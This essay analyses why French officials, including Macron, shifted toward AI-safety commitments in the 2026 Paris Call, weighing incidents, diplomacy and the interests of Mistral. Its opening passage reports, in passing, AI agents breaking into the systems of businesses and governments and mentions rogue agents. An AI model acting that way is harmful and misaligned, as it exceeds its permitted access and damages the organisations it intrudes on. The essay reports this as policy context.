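Macron provides the best evidence of a change of belief. He said people had "already seen" the risks, which contradicts what Bouverot said before the 2025 summit. The obvious reason is that AI agents had spent the summer breaking into the systems of businesses and governments. If French officials had doubted the danger for lack of evidence, they should have changed their minds once it appeared. This favours the simple explanation that sceptics had judged the arguments and found them weak.

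The previous summit was considerably different. In February 2025 Macron told regional newspapers, "We should not be afraid of innovation" (Arab News, *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears*, 2025). The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that readers had to squint to find anything about safety in the summit's 799-word final statement.

But the change in belief was limited. On the day of the Call, Macron said in *Les Échos* that governments had to deal with AI's dangers to children, democratic security and national security (Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026)). He was ready to ban uses of AI that put children at risk. A rogue agent might come under national security, but he did not list extinction. A person can conclude that agents misbehave, and that states should be able to test and stop them, and still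 regard human extinction as fiction. Mensch's position is close to this.

French officials also changed their position less than some others who had watched the same incidents. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called for an international authority in September. Macron shifted two months later, and only to supporting voluntary commitments. The milder cultural claim predicts that such a gap would remain. But comparing one politician from each country provides weak evidence, and Macron had a national champion to consider, while Wildberger did not.

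### Diplomacy

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France was not among them (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Seven weeks later France hosted the Paris Call, a declaration on much the same subject. The Paris Call cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the efforts it builds on, which is probably the September appeal.

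The French government may have objected to something in the September text. Still, the sequence fits the Gaullist account, in which Paris resists a text from elsewhere and then writes its own. Macron told *Les Échos* that France would support European regulation and push the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same. Yet the list of participants that ABC Color took from the Élysée's communiqué includes the United Nations and the OECD but no representative of the EU, the body with binding rules.

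The meeting also continued talks on access to American technology. France hosted the G7 at Évian in June, just after Washington's order had led Anthropic to withdraw its best models. According to SecurityWeek, that dispute fuelled European distrust of American dominance. The National (2026) described the G7 as pitching a "trusted partnership" to the heads of AI companies in the hope of sharing frontier models, and a country that wants to be trusted with such models has a reason to show that it takes their dangers seriously. ABC Color reports that the November meeting followed up those contacts.

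Diplomacy explains why Macron wanted to host a meeting better than it explains the meeting's subject. He also wanted to lead in 2025, when he chose to focus on adoption and investment. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed that year's summit declaration, whereas the Paris Call had nine at most. If Macron had only wanted signatures, he could have repeated the 2025 approach. Something had made safety worth leading on by the autumn of 2026, most likely the incidents.

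### Rules that French industry can live with

The Paris Call would place little burden on Mistral. It protects open weights, limits shutdown to what a developer controls, leaves standards to national authorities and promises companies legal certainty. Mensch's answer to the incidents was better containment and monitoring, which Mistral sells. French officials no longer had to choose between supporting the company and signing a text on loss of control.

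Some French advocates of AI safety had, for their part, been moving towards industrial policy. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a paper by CeSIA, Bengio and researchers in Britain, Germany and Sweden. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries pool computing power, data and talent, which the Forum justified on grounds of sovereignty, competitiveness and security. This makes concern about advanced AI a reason to build some of it in Europe. Ministers can accept that much more easily than a request to stop, which may have helped the advocates to be heard. SaferAI and the French foreign-policy institute Ifri were among the four civil-society organisations that signed the Call.

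The Franco-Dutch investment meeting at the Élysée followed on 2 December, just over three weeks after the Call. The projects agreed there had no fixed timetables or budgets either, so the vagueness of the Paris Call is not in itself a sign that Macron cared less about safety. The funding is better evidence of his priorities. Macron wanted to mobilise about €50 billion to keep Mistral at the frontier, whereas the Call's signatories pledged no money for evaluation.

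Macron seems to regard safety as a condition for selling and using AI. The text supports this reading, since its stated aim is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". If he expected AI to end in catastrophe, he would be unlikely to race to build more of it unless he thought a French laboratory would be more careful than an American one, and he has not made that argument.

AI risk has also reportedly been absent from the campaign for the spring 2027 presidential election. If French elites had become seriously alarmed, some candidate would have had reason to raise it, especially since most French respondents told pollsters in 2023 that they wanted a pause. But candidates neglect many serious subjects, and Dutch party leaders mostly joked about AI risk.

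The readings have different consequences for the four explanations:

| If the main cause of the 2026 change was | Cultural | Industrial | Network | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New beliefs after the incidents | Traditions did not stop officials from learning, though they may have slowed them | Interests did not stop them either, even though the interests had grown | Events achieved what advocates had not, perhaps with wording the advocates supplied | Officials moved without waiting for LeCun or Mensch |
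| Diplomatic positioning | Gaullism matters, Descartes does not | Supports the independence version, but shows that independence can lead to safety talk as well as dismissal | Advocates were useful to a government that already wanted a text | No clear consequence |
| Rules that suit French industry | Adds little beyond the vocabulary | Strong support for both versions | Advocates succeed when their proposals fit industrial policy | Company researchers can support safety measures without changing their view of extinction |

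Industrial compatibility best explains the Paris Call's content, especially its omissions, but not its date. Safety texts that placed little burden on Mistral had been available since Bletchley, yet in February 2025 the organisers in Paris chose banners about science fiction instead. The incidents explain why that posture became embarrassing in 2026. Diplomacy probably affected the Call's form and venue, but this explanation is the hardest to refute, because almost anything a president does in front of other leaders can look like positioning.

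French officials' response to a rule that would burden Mistral could separate these readings better than another declaration. Such a rule might require developers to delay publishing a model's weights until outsiders had tested it for loss of control. If officials supported it, convenience would be hard to accept as the explanation. If they fought it as they fought the foundation-model duties in 2023, the change of 2026 will have been mainly in what they are willing to say. Macron's successor will probably have to make that choice, and will also decide whether INESIA gets its own staff and money.
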